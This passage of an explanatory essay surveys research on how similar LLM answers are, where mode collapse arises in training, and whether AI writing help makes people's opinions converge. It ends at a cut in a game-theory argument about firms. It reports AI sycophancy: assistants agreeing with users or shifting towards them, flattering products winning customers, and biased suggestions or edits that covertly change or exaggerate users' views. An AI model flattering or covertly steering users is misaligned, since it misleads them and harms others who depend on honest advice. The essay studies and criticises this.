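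This score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the passages have nothing in common. Averaging it over pairs of answers from one model measures repetition, and averaging it over pairs from different models measures how similar the models' answers are.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurements of this kind. They collected 26,070 real chatbot requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or suggesting ideas. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from each model, with settings that allowed considerable randomness. For the 25 models they describe in detail, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair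 of models.

Some of the overlap was word for word. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group wrote that it is a weaver. The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

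### A stricter comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that this baseline is far too low, because any two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, whoever wrote them.

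Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues had shared answers from 43 of their models for this purpose. Schaeffer and colleagues separated the ideas in two ways, once with an AI system that read the answers and once with an algorithm that grouped the embeddings.

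| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | About 0.05% |
| Same request, different ideas (AI labels) | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same request, different ideas (grouped embeddings) | 0.72 | 32% |
| Same request, all pairs (Jiang and colleagues) | Not given | 61% |

Much, but not all, of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured thus comes from answering the same request. Their pairs still exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas do.

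Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the time example with 15 newer models, collecting 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. More than thirty rarer comparisons also appeared. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.) In the original answers, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and many less common ones, not two clusters.

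The less common answers make the responses look more varied than they were, because many came from five models that tended to list several metaphors for time. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, 85.1% used the river. But time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it exaggerates how similar AI answers are. They argue only that the published evidence fails to establish a hivemind, not that AI answers are diverse. The newer models they tested were about as repetitive as the older ones, with an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model.

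Jiang and colleagues word their claims differently across versions of their paper. Schaeffer and colleagues quote one version's statement that the answers "form just two primary clusters". In another version, Jiang and colleagues mention only two visually prominent regions in a plot, and say that unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

Neither team compared the models with people. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and if asked for a metaphor, they might choose it as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

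### Are people more varied?

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models on 96 prompts that asked for a single word, such as "Name a tree", giving each model every prompt eight times. It compared answers by counting exact matches, so it didn't need embeddings. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Oak made up 95% of the trees named, and hammer made up 95% of the tools. When the models could pick any word, 46% of answers were "serendipity".

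Parikh could compare the models with people in 20 categories, using an older psychological survey that recorded which example each person listed first. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. On average, the models' most common answer made up 69% of their answers, compared with 36% for people. The clearest exception was countries, because 66% of the people named their own, the United States, which the models almost never named.

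The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates in about 2004, and they wrote lists whereas the models had to give one word. But a broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers. So this is fairly good evidence that models are more alike than people, at least for one-word answers. It is weaker evidence about letters to a council, where there is much more room to differ.

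Using several assistants may not help much either. When models did not give the most common answer, they tended to give the same alternative. For example, when models were asked to name a condiment, 91% of the answers other than ketchup were mustard.

### Where in training the similarity appears

Researchers long blamed the later stages of training for this loss of variety, which they call mode collapse. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that the base model learns it first and later training only brings it out. They measured how similar a model's answers were to one another after each training stage, using Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests.

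| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that models' answers are already very similar after fine-tuning and that later training stages make them only modestly more so. That describes OLMo well, but Tülu much less so. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have similarity scores of 0.70 to 0.72, and the fine-tuned Tülu models score barely above that. Preference training then raised their scores by nearly 0.1, which is most of the difference between that baseline and their final score. The baseline comes from other models' answers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that preference training matters more in some pipelines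 than Fortier and colleagues' conclusion implies.

Parikh's one-word test fits their account better. He measured, in bits, how surprising each model's answers would be to someone who knew only the other models' answers. Each additional bit means an answer is half as likely. OLMo 3.1 32B fell from 5.88 bits as a base model to 2.44 after fine-tuning, and then only to 2.15 by the end of training. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. But the probabilities in the base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

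### Does fine-tuning create similar answers or reveal them?

To find out what fine-tuning contributes, Fortier and colleagues trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors. The metaphors taught the model the format "[topic] is a [something]", but none of them covered the five topics the researchers planned to test or used the comparisons they expected to see. The trained model still usually compared time to a river and nostalgia to a photograph, though its answers about hope varied more. Across the five topics, the most common comparison made up 39% of answers on average. Since the examples could not have taught the model these comparisons, it must have learned them from the text it was first trained on.

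Fortier and colleagues then added a single metaphor for each topic. When this was the model's existing favourite, its average share of answers rose to 69%. When it was the model's sixth choice, it appeared in only 1–12% of answers. When it was deliberately odd, such as time as a sandwich or nostalgia as a cupcake, the model did not use it at all. They conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but can't introduce it.

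They also tested base models, which have had no further training. When Llama's base model was given only the start of a sentence about time, its continuations varied and included comparisons to a rubber band and a worm. When the prompt began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of them compared time to a river. With the same opening, OLMo 3's base model compared time to a thief in 85% of its continuations, and Qwen3's did so in 76%. Placing three well-known metaphors before the sentence had a similar effect. With three less conventional ones, 71% of Llama's answers used something other than the two most common metaphors, and those answers included 26 different comparisons.

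A base model can therefore give either a narrow or a wide range of answers, depending on the context. A cheerful offer of help makes a conventional answer likely, perhaps because such offers usually come before conventional answers in the training text. Nearly every company trains its assistant to write roughly this way.

Repetition within a model and similarity between models may also have partly different causes. OLMo 3's base model preferred the thief, but all the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its later stages use the river, as most other assistants do. Base models may each have their own favourites, and later training may make those favourites more alike. A few printed samples can't establish this, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

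### Five to seven sandwiches

Fine-tuning can introduce an unlikely answer, though this takes more repetition than introducing a likely one. When Fortier and colleagues repeated the sandwich metaphor in the training data, the model began to use it after five to seven copies, less than 1% of a set of about a thousand examples. Their results therefore don't support the strong form of their conclusion.

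They reply that even one copy is a strong test, because models converge on many answers that never appear in their fine-tuning data. This is a good argument that fine-tuning data is not the usual source of convergence, but it doesn't rule out developers using such data to reduce it. Parikh's results also suggest that later training has some influence. OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never chose "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but the fine-tuned model chose it 14% of the time, more than any other answer. The word occurs in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. However, the base model had to answer in a different format, so the two models' rates aren't strictly comparable.

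A model taught to answer "sandwich" every time would be as repetitive as before. To make its answers diverse, a developer would need to supply many alternatives for many kinds of request, and Fortier and colleagues did not test changes on that scale. But one of their checks suggests that odd examples can make a model rely less on its usual answers, even when it doesn't copy the examples. When the researchers retrained all of the model's parameters with a single food metaphor per topic, no food appeared in its answers, yet the share using its most common metaphor fell for every topic. It fell from 79% to 32% for nostalgia, but by only 4 percentage points for doubt and hope.

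The experiments covered five metaphor topics and one small base model, so they don't show what happens in a large commercial assistant. Products already in use provide better evidence on whether convergence is inevitable. DeepSeek trained v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same base model. In Parikh's test, v3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and v3.2 scored 3.23, so v3.2's answers were on average about a third as likely to match those of other models. The scores were closer, at 1.48 and 2.03 bits, when he asked for each model's single most likely answer, so the later training mostly made v3.2 sample more widely. Parikh concludes that collapse is not inevitable and that training choices determine its degree.

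### How preference training narrows the choice

A base model is already more likely to give one answer than others, and preference training can widen the gap. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute this effect of preference training to people's tendency to prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They found signs of this bias in datasets of human preferences.

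The formula for preference training, in which each answer's old probability is multiplied by e^(βr), shows how this could work. Suppose the reward r for an answer is its quality plus a bonus for familiarity, a × ln(old probability). Then

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + βa) × e^(β × quality)

Suppose a model has three equally good metaphors and initially uses a river 60% of the time, a thief 30% and a loaf of bread 10%. If raters have no preference for the familiar, a is zero and these proportions stay the same. But if βa is 1, the proportions are squared and rescaled to 78%, 20% and 2%, so the loaf almost disappears even though nobody thought it was worse.

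Errors in the reward model can have a similar effect. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models' scores matched human ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may score one answer higher than another that people consider equally good, and training can amplify that small difference, just as it can amplify a mild preference for agreement.

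This mechanism requires a base model that already favours some answers, so it is compatible with Fortier and colleagues' main finding. It is also easier to correct than their conclusion implies, because developers can change what the reward measures.

### What users can do

The simplest way to get more varied answers is to reword the request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of their metaphor request on all fifteen models and twelve topics. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five raised the measured diversity of the answers. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%.

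However, the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. The share of answers that could not be assigned to any one idea also rose from 20% to around 40%. The researchers did not check the quality of the answers. The new wording may have made the language more varied without adding many ideas.

Another limit of asking for something unusual is that models often give the same unusual answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 kinds, compared with 4 when he asked for just a fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Forty residents who each ask for an unusual objection to the bus lane may all receive the same one.

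In verbalized sampling, a more systematic method, the user asks for several answers with the probability of each, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities". A request for one joke tends to produce the model's most likely one, while a request for a distribution also produces alternatives. Zhang and colleagues report that the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with ordinary prompting, without reducing factual accuracy or safety, and that more capable models benefited more.

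Asking a model for probabilities may add little to the benefit of asking for several answers. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared asking for answers with their probabilities to asking only for all the answers to a question. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 87.2% with probabilities and 92.8% without them, while a small Llama model covered 93.8% with them and 92.4% without. These were simple questions with lists of possible answers, so the result may not apply to poems. But a user who asks for ten different objections, without probabilities, probably gets much of the benefit.

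### What product makers can do

Most people won't reword their requests, but the company that builds the product can do it for them by adding the new wording to its standing instructions. It can also generate several answers and show a varied selection. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that neither method requires changes to the model or effort from the user.

Product makers can also adjust how a model generates text, although this has been less successful. According to research cited in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026), raising the temperature, a setting that makes less likely words more common, adds more incoherence than novelty. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, a method that drops very unlikely words so that the temperature can go higher, but 61% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. They took this as a reason to look to training as well. Schaeffer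 and colleagues reply that min-p had never been shown to increase diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods. The temperature setting also isn't always available. When Parikh requested a temperature of zero, 47 of the 105 services ignored the setting, including every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 onwards.

Reasoning modes, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, seem to make answers more conventional. Parikh tested 25 models whose reasoning can be turned off, and 22 of them gave less common answers with it off. A product maker could turn reasoning off for brainstorming and leave it on for arithmetic.

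How much variety is desirable depends on the task. Rios-Sialer argues that diversity is meaningful only in context, and that the people affected should say which differences matter. The council needs to hear about different problems, not to get forty different dates for the consultation or one objection in forty styles. It could not have learned from even a very varied model that delivery vans can't reach the pharmacy, unless the man who knew this had mentioned it.

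### What only model developers can do

Only developers can change the training data and the reward. They could include several good answers to the same request in the fine-tuning examples, or adjust the reward so that familiar answers don't score higher than equally good unfamiliar ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises them to track the variety of a model's answers and the spread of its rewards during training, and to treat a simultaneous fall in both as a sign of collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) and *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) both propose changes to training as remedies.

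Training for variety can make answers worse. Phi-4 was the most distinctive model in Parikh's census, but when he checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 gave, 7 were invalid, such as "barometer" for a kind of weather. Returning to a base model for its variety isn't clearly an improvement either. Fortier and colleagues cite work by Alexander Shypula and others in which preference-trained models did better than base and fine-tuned ones when quality was counted as well as variety, since an incoherent answer adds no useful variety.

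Schaeffer and colleagues argue that it is premature to demand expensive changes to training while prompting is cheap and training remedies remain unproven. This is fair as a criticism of the evidence, but prompting has so far done more to vary the wording of answers than to add ideas. It also helps only where somebody has thought to use it, so everyone else gets the default set by the developer.

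## Do similar answers make people's opinions more alike?

The forty letters against the bus lane make the same points in the same order, but the residents who sent them may not think alike. They may have had forty different objections and let the assistant replace them with its own, or some may have had no firm view until they read what it wrote. The council can't tell from the letters which of these happened.

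Evidence that people's wording or ideas have become more alike doesn't show that their opinions have, though it is often cited as if it did. People can share wording and still argue for opposite sides. They can also share ideas and disagree. The shopkeeper and the cyclist, for example, both discuss deliveries but disagree about the lane. Opinions can also converge while people's wording and ideas stay different. Two residents can share an opinion, one because of parking and the other because of noise.

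### How assistants change what people write

An early experiment found that AI help can improve each person's work while making the work as a whole less varied. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one story idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Stories by writers offered up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness (roughly, how publishable they were) than unaided stories.

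But stories by writers with access to AI were also more like one another. On a 100-point scale, similarity rose by 0.9 points when writers could get one idea from AI and by 0.7 when they could get up to five. Both increases are about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains while readers get a narrower range of stories. The study tested ideas in fiction and didn't ask writers for their opinions.

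Political writing shows a similar loss of variety. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote a version from each person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the person edited it until it reflected their view. About 10,000 readers, who didn't know which version they were reading, judged the writers on 29 attributes, such as confidence, anger and education. Writers seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 when they had AI help.

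They also seemed slightly more extreme, by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 7.8 points more confident. The AI made people whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure seem 18.3 points more confident, but added only 2.6 points for people who already sounded confident. A council could therefore read forty confident letters from residents who were mostly a little worried. These figures measure readers' impressions, and the writers' own opinions may not have changed.

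*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect. The researchers gave 55 of 100 participants a chatbot to help with an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Those who had the chatbot write much of their essay were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But participants chose how much to use it, and those without a firm view may have relied on it more.

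Abdulhai and colleagues have better evidence from essays on self-driving cars that 86 students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. When the students revised their own drafts, they made small changes that went in different directions. Three AI models made larger changes, and all pushed the essays in the same direction, even when asked only to correct the grammar. One student had written that "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. After an AI model's grammar edit, the sentence read as if the student looked forward to the day when Americans could "truly reap their advantages".

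The two findings about extremity may be compatible. The writers in Röttger's study told the AI their positions, and it argued firmly for them. The heavy users in the happiness experiment may often not have given the chatbot a position, and it tends to present both sides of an open question.

### Can writing suggestions change attitudes?

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an assistant's influence on writing extends to the writer's own views. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to favour one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for its side in their posts.

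In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinions by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical assistant shifted them by 0.19 in the other direction. Both effects were small, but few people noticed the bias. Even among those whose views the assistant opposed, only 30% found its suggestions unbalanced.

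Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that biased suggestions in the first experiment moved views on standardised testing by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. A plain list of the same arguments had less effect. The second experiment covered four other topics, including the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured people's views weeks beforehand, so they could confirm that individuals had changed their minds. Warning people about the bias made no difference. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* adds that views also shifted among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

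An assistant can shift people's opinions without making them more alike. Suppose three residents rate the bus lane 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and an assistant moves each of them up by half a point. Their average rises, but they disagree as much as before. Opinions become more alike only if people far from the assistant's position move towards it more than people close to it do. Two assistants with opposite biases could even push their users' opinions further apart.

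The researchers also made these assistants much more biased than ordinary ones are meant to be. *IssueBench* (2025) lets researchers measure how models lean without being told to, using about 2.5 million realistic writing requests on 212 political issues.

It is also unclear how long the shifts last. Jakesch surveyed participants in the same session as the writing task, and the later experiments measured only short-term effects. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had classified medical-style images with a biased system's advice repeated its mistakes when they later worked alone. But none of these studies tracked political opinions over months of ordinary use.

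### Do conversations bring opinions closer together?

In the largest test so far, conversations with chatbots changed opinions without making them more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six leading models. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as tax, voting and climate, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of the people who had them said they had changed their views.

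Hewitt and colleagues chose proposals that earlier deliberative polls had covered. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers measure opinions before and after. The polls reduced the spread of opinion by 0.13 points on an 11-point scale. After the chatbot conversations, the spread was about 0.1 points larger, but this increase did not differ significantly from the one in the travel group. The gap between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 points in the polls and did not change measurably after the chatbot conversations.

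One possible reason, which Hewitt and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that the chatbots agreed with people more than fellow citizens would have. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) offers some support. In its debates between people and a chatbot that took the other side, people's opinions moved by about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, which could be chance, while the chatbot moved 1.2 points towards the person. The gap between them usually narrowed, mostly because the chatbot changed its position.

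Another possibility is that chatbots mainly persuade people with moderate views. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots instructed to persuade them. Moderates seemed easier to convince, while people with extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. This pattern comes from reading the conversations and needs a proper test. If it is right, the average opinion could shift while extreme views stayed where they were.

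The main evidence for convergence is the economic experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, in which an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together. Their guesses about what others would choose also converged, by 0.11 standard deviations, so people may have treated the chatbot as a guide to what most people do. But few of the tasks were political, and people may change their minds more easily about a savings account than about a tax.

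*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) predicts the opposite. It argues that language models affirm whoever they are talking to, which could soften exchanges between opponents. But people mostly talk politics with their own side, so this affirmation would reinforce each side's views and move the two sides further apart.

### When agreement makes a group worse

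Even if opinions did converge, that could be good or bad. It would help if everyone stopped believing the shopkeeper's outdated trade figure. But people who used to make different mistakes might all start making the same one.

The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed why separate judgements are valuable. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are:

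P(majority right) = sum over k from 51 to 101 of C(101, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(101−k) ≈ 0.98

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. Each voter is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, but their errors mostly cancel out, so the group is right about 98% of the time.

Now suppose all 101 people copy one source that is right 90% of the time. Each person has a good reason to copy, because it makes them much more accurate than before. But when the source is wrong, everyone is wrong, so the group's chance of error rises from 2% to 10%.

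Much less copying can have nearly the same effect. If the source is wrong and a sixth of the people who would have been right follow it, the share who are right falls from 60% to 50%. Any more copying than that will usually produce a wrong majority. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether sets of faces looked mostly happy or mostly sad, and changed their answer 32.7% of the time when an AI disagreed. If the 101 voters switched at that rate, each would be right about 70% of the time, but the group would still be right only about 90% of the time. That rate comes from a quick visual task, and people may change their answers less often on political questions.

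The size of the group matters too. Nine independent councillors who are each right 60% of the time reach a correct majority only 73% of the time, so they would do better to copy the source. A group needs about 41 such councillors to match the source's accuracy. Real people are not fully independent, because they read the same newspapers and repeat the same rumours. If a common misconception makes each of the 101 councillors right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time even when their errors are otherwise independent, so a good shared source would help them greatly.

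Academic peer review depends on separate judgements. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Their scores averaged a full point higher than those in human reviews, and they focused less on a paper's clarity and significance. If the reviewers of a paper all rely on similar models, their judgements are less independent, and the editor learns less from having several of them.

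The calculation also works only if there is a right answer. Residents can be right or wrong about whether the lane would slow deliveries, but whether deliveries matter more than safer cycling depends partly on their priorities. If everyone adopts the same priorities because an assistant suggested them, the council loses information about what residents want, even if nobody makes a factual mistake.

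### The case that chatbots spread well-supported beliefs

Some writers welcome a degree of convergence. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public, and that language models are "a technocratising force" shifting it back (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). Williams builds on Dylan Matthews's claim that these models are an "epistemically converging" technology that brings people's views of reality closer together. As Hvylya describes the argument, social media rewards division, while developers build assistants to give accurate, balanced answers that agree with expert opinion.

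Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* discusses an article that makes a similar case with data from the Cooperative Election Study, an American survey. It compares chatbots to radio and television, which were expensive to run and so favoured the views of elites and experts. This may not reassure everyone, since broadcasters could also spread elites' mistakes.

*DeliberationBench* is probably the best experimental evidence for this view. On average, the chatbots moved opinions on the proposals in the same direction as the deliberative polls had, while conversations about travel did not. Hewitt and colleagues treat the polls as a standard because participants hear opposing arguments and can question experts. A poll can't prove that a policy is right, but people are less likely to object to a deliberative poll's influence than to a company's.

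Hewitt and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that support the argument. Costello and colleagues found that conversations with AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and Luettgau and colleagues found that chatbots increased people's political knowledge as effectively as internet searches did. A chatbot may therefore inform people no better than a search engine if they are willing to look things up, but they may be less guarded with it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people resisted opposing views less when they came from a chatbot, because they saw it as less biased than a person and less intent on persuading them.

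That would make chatbots good at spreading both truths and errors, so it matters whether different assistants make different errors. The six models in *DeliberationBench* changed people's views in very similar ways, and Hewitt and colleagues note earlier evidence that models' political biases are highly correlated. Asking a second assistant may therefore add little independent judgement.

Assistants also offer a narrower range of claims than a search does. For *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) collected 70 million claims from 27 models on 155 topics. The variety of claims has grown substantially over three years, but every system they tested offered less variety than the top Google results. Letting models draw on web pages generally increased variety, while larger models offered less of it than smaller ones. If variety keeps growing, people may be able to converge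 on well-supported beliefs with less loss of variety than now.

### A model of shared and personal assistants

Developers could try to keep people different by giving each of them a different assistant. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examine this mathematically. Their model covers only writing style, which they represent as the shares of different features in a person's text. At each step, a writer's style changes as follows:

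new style = (1 − α) × old style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

Here α is how fast the writer adapts, and λ is how strongly the writer conforms to the assistant. Thejaswi and colleagues compare three arrangements. In one, everybody uses the same assistant, which never changes. In another, everybody still shares one assistant, but its developer keeps retraining it on what users write. In the last, each person has a personal assistant that learns partly from that person and partly from everyone:

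new assistant = β × old assistant + (1 − β) × [ρ × this writer's text + (1 − ρ) × everyone's average text]

The number β is how much of its old style the assistant keeps, and ρ is the degree of personalisation.

Suppose the shopkeeper likes to make 80% of his sentences blunt, and the cyclist prefers 20%. The assistant starts at 10%. If λ is ½ and ρ is ⅔, and only these two people use the assistants, they end up as follows:

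| Type of assistant | Shopkeeper | Cyclist | Gap between the two people | Assistant's own style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 45% | 15% | 30 points | 10% |
| Shared, retrained on users' text | 65% | 35% | 30 points | 50% |
| Personal, retrained on users' text | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 points | 65% for him, 35% for the cyclist |

A shared assistant halves the original gap, from 60 points to 30, with or without retraining. Retraining only changes where the two people end up, because the assistant moves to their average and no longer imposes its developer's style. In general, if everyone conforms equally, a shared assistant leaves a fraction 1 − λ of the original difference and a personal one leaves (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ). In simulations with 100 writers, full personalisation tripled the final diversity, from 0.057 to 0.171 on the researchers' measure.

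Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why people would conform more than is good for the group. In their model, a writer who conforms gains b from being easy to read, loses c by departing from a preferred style, and gains θ from standing out. When one writer conforms, the others stand out less, but the writer has no reason to take that into account. With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1 for everyone, each person chooses a conformity level of λ = ⅔, but λ = ½ would be best for the group. Writing would be 2.25 times as diverse at that level, a ratio that Thejaswi and colleagues call the "price of monoculture". If nobody values distinctiveness (θ = 0), the group loses nothing, and a common style makes everyone easier to read.

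The numbers in the simulations are not estimates of real-world quantities. The model also leaves out colleagues, newspapers and every other influence on how people write.

### Preserving differences without flattering people

Personalisation preserves diversity in this model by making each assistant more like its user. In the example, the shopkeeper ends up 15 points from a retrained shared assistant but only 7.5 from his own. With full personalisation, each assistant exactly matches its user's preferred style, and people stay as different from one another as they would like to be.

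This is harmless when it only affects how blunt the sentences are. Thejaswi and colleagues don't apply the model to opinions, but an assistant that moved towards its user's opinions in the same way would be sycophantic. The shopkeeper and the cyclist would go on disagreeing about the bus lane because their assistants wouldn't challenge either of them. The evidence on training showed that real assistants already agree with users more when they have a profile of them.

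Making assistants less agreeable could make people's opinions more alike. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports a study in which 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that always agreed. The difference between the disagreeing and agreeing chatbots was not statistically significant in this small sample. If everybody used the same persuasive assistant and it held to its own view, it might correct many errors, but it could also draw everyone towards that view.

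The conflict is less severe if developers personalise only some things. An assistant could help the shopkeeper write about deliveries and the cyclist about safety, in their own styles, and tell both that the trade figure is out of date. They would then share a fact and keep their different priorities. The assistant would also have to give each the other side's best point.

It also matters whether people write their own thoughts before using AI. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, the AI distorted readers' impressions about half as much when it worked from a person's full paragraph as when it had only a rating of the proposal. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the autocomplete experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he asks AI for help.

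Another option is to show people how common an answer is and let them decide whether to depart from it. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested such an interface on 16 people. Ten agreed that homogenisation was a real concern, but not all wanted the system to make their text more unusual. One preferred to see the most common answers and then revise the text themselves.

People may still choose the version that makes them sound like everyone else. In Röttger's study, writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, although most disliked the idea of seeming more extreme than they were. Warnings didn't change their choices, and instructing the AI to preserve their position didn't reduce the exaggeration of their views. A reward model that picked the least distorted of several drafts did reduce it, but writers were then less willing to accept the AI's text.

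## Do commercial incentives push developers towards these effects?

A developer that makes its AI exaggerate writers' views less might lose customers to one that doesn't, if writers are less willing to accept the resulting text.

The general worry is that developers gain when people keep using an assistant, while much of the harm from bad advice falls on others. If flattery keeps the shopkeeper subscribing, the developer collects his fee, but nobody compensates the councillors who have to correct his outdated trade figure or the cyclist who has to argue with a more stubborn neighbour. Economists call harm to outsiders a negative externality. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, apply the idea to language models and add that companies may answer for such harm only when a court finds them liable.

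An externality isn't enough to make flattery inevitable. Flattery also has to win customers whom a candid assistant would lose.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms sell assistants, and each must make its product either candid or flattering. The table shows what a firm earns, in invented units, for each choice its rival might make.

| | Rival is candid | Rival flatters |
|---|---|---|
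| Firm is candid | 10 | 6 |
| Firm flatters | 13 | 8 |

If its rival is candid, a firm earns 13 by flattering and 10 by being candid. If its rival flatters, the firm earns 8 by flattering and 6 by being candid. Flattering earns more either way, so it is the dominant strategy. Both firms therefore flatter and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had been candid. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can lead two firms to flatter even when both would rather sell a candid product.

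Now suppose flattery costs a firm 4, perhaps through a fine or a poor score in an influential ranking. Against a candid rival, a firm now earns 9 by flattering and 10 by being candid. Against a flattering rival, it earns 4 by flattering and 6 by being candid. Candour is more profitable whatever the rival does, so both firms choose it, earn 10 and avoid the penalty. Any cost above 3 would have this effect. With a cost between 2 and 3, flattery is more profitable only against a candid rival, so one firm flatters and the other stays candid.

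The dilemma also vanishes if users don't reward extra flattery. The lone flatterer earns 13 only because it takes customers from its rival. If nobody switches for flattery and some people find it tiresome, a flattering firm might earn 8 and a candid one 10, whatever the other does. Both firms would then choose candour without any penalty. Conlon and Schwardmann found no demand for more flattery than products already offer, but nobody has measured how many users would leave for a less flattering assistant, so we don't know which payoffs developers face.

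Real firms also make this choice repeatedly. Suppose each firm stays candid until the other flatters, and then flatters forever. Cheating earns 3 extra now (13 instead of 10) and loses 2 in every later period (8 instead of 10). If a firm values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, candour holds when

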